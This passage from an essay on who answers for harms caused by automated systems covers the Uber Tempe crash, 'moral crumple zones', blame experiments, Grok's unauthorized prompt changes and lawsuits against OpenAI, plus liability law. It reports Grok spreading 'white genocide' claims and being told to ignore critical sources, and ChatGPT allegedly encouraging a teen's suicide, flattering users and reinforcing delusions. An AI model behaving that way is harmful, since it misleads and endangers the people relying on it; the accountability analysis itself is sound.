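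Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account, saying she had been reading work messages on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. One of them argued that Uber had made a crash "not a question of if but when" by removing the second operator, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

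Vasquez could have watched the road, but Uber's executives had evidently also been able to provide better conditions for control. Before testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, set up an independent safety department and had a new camera system alert supervisors when operators looked away.

Even this thorough investigation did not establish which executives made the decisions. The only individuals in the NTSB's 19 findings are Vasquez and Herzberg. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A company that wants to know who should answer has to continue the investigation itself.

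### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Tempe crash as one example of how people misplace responsibility when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room did not show the level of cooling water directly, and managers had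 kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A definition of correct operation can also create a crumple zone. Elish explains that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover control, the fault is by definition hers alone. A supplier could do the same to loan officers by specifying that its network works correctly as long as an officer can override the score. Every wrongful refusal would then be the officer's mistake, even if she had two minutes for each application and no way to check the score. An investigator should look for such definitions in contracts and manuals, and ask who wrote them.

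Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25 radiation machine, where press reports blamed the computer. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief said soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator. A company should therefore avoid naming a culprit until its investigator has examined the design and release decisions.

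Two sets of experiments suggest when people are most likely to excuse the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

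In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du compared crashes that the human driver caused with equivalent crashes that the automation caused. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly and assigned more blame to the automation and its creators.

People are willing to blame the technology when it fails alone, but they seem to pay less attention to its failure when a human makes a mistake at the same time. This pattern fits the Tempe case, and would also fit one in which a loan officer approved a bad score without reading the file. However, participants were judging short invented stories about cars, and neither set of experiments was designed to compare engineers with executives.

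The idea of a crumple zone should not automatically excuse operators either. Vasquez had more control than the Therac-25 technicians, who could not tell that the machine was delivering an overdose. But the NTSB also noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and she had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Whenever an operator makes a mistake, an investigator can ask who arranged the work so that one person's lapse was enough to cause harm.

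### Grok's "unauthorized modification"

Companies can also blame an employee whom nobody outside the company can identify. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a new employee who had changed the instructions without approval.

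It happened again in May, when Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* reports xAI's announcement that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". xAI promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

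This behaviour came from a change somebody made to Grok's instructions, not from anything Grok had learned. xAI could identify the minute of the change and reverse it, but it left most of the investigator's other questions unanswered. It did not name the person, describe their role or explain how they had bypassed the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI also did not say what happened to those involved.

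A determined insider can sometimes defeat good safeguards, so the May incident alone would not show that managers were careless. But their position is much weaker because they had known since the February incident that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people. An investigator would ask who was in charge of the review process, what that person changed after February, and whether anyone tested it. She would also ask why round-the-clock monitoring came only after the May incident, since executives decide whether to pay for it.

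### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* names as defendants the chief executive, Sam Altman, and ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors listed as "John Doe". The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* keeps the same individual defendants. American plaintiffs use such placeholders when they believe someone made a harmful decision but need the company's documents to identify that person. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT.

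Several similar suits have followed. One joined other cases in a coordinated California proceeding in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families.

The allegation that bears most directly on senior management concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another plaintiff, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of safety testing into one week because of competition. If that is true, he took away time that OpenAI's staff needed to control the model, and he should answer for the release. The plaintiffs still have to prove it and show that longer testing would have made a difference to the person who was harmed.

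That second point depends on which version the person used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between its launch and Adam Raine's death on 11 April 2025. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew that month came out two weeks after he died, so it cannot have contributed to his death, although earlier versions may have had similar faults. An investigator would therefore need to know which version Adam used, and to see the testing schedules from before and after the launch date changed, the safety team's requests and Altman's replies.

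State governments have sued too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names Altman alongside five OpenAI entities. In October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. These reported allegations concern the product's design and effects more than particular executives' decisions.

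OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The reply describes current protections, so it does not help establish who approved earlier versions. Few companies would discuss individual decisions in a press statement during a lawsuit, so this omission is not evidence against anyone.

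### Laws against blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *AB 316* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains the concern behind the law, which is that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and courts may then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

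The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Californian law applied to the credit-scoring network, the supplier could not argue that the network was to blame, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the network would learn. This is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. If the supplier's engineers had warned in writing that they could not predict the network's behaviour, this defence would be much less convincing. The supplier and the lender could also blame each other.

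Under AB 316, neither an engineer nor an executive who is a defendant can blame the machine. But if the engineer asked for a test and the executive refused it, the law does not determine which of them should answer for the failure.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

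Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. Suppose the factory's maintenance system entered the market in 2027 and its supplier controlled how it learned. The supplier could not avoid paying the injured operator by proving that the system worked perfectly when delivered.

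The Directive would not help the refused loan applicants, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It does give companies a reason to preserve evidence, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. A supplier that overwrites old versions to save storage space could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

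Liability under the Directive falls on businesses such as manufacturers and importers. The maintenance system's supplier would owe the operator the same compensation whether an engineer had made a mistake, an executive had refused to pay for a test, or everyone had been careful. This is a great advantage for the operator, who does not have to find out what happened inside the company. But it also means a case can end before anyone asks who made which decision.

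An executive who refused the test may therefore prefer a quick settlement, so she should not decide whether the company investigates. The board should order an investigation even when the company accepts liability and pays at once. It should also require the executives to explain their decisions before the supplier lets the system learn again.
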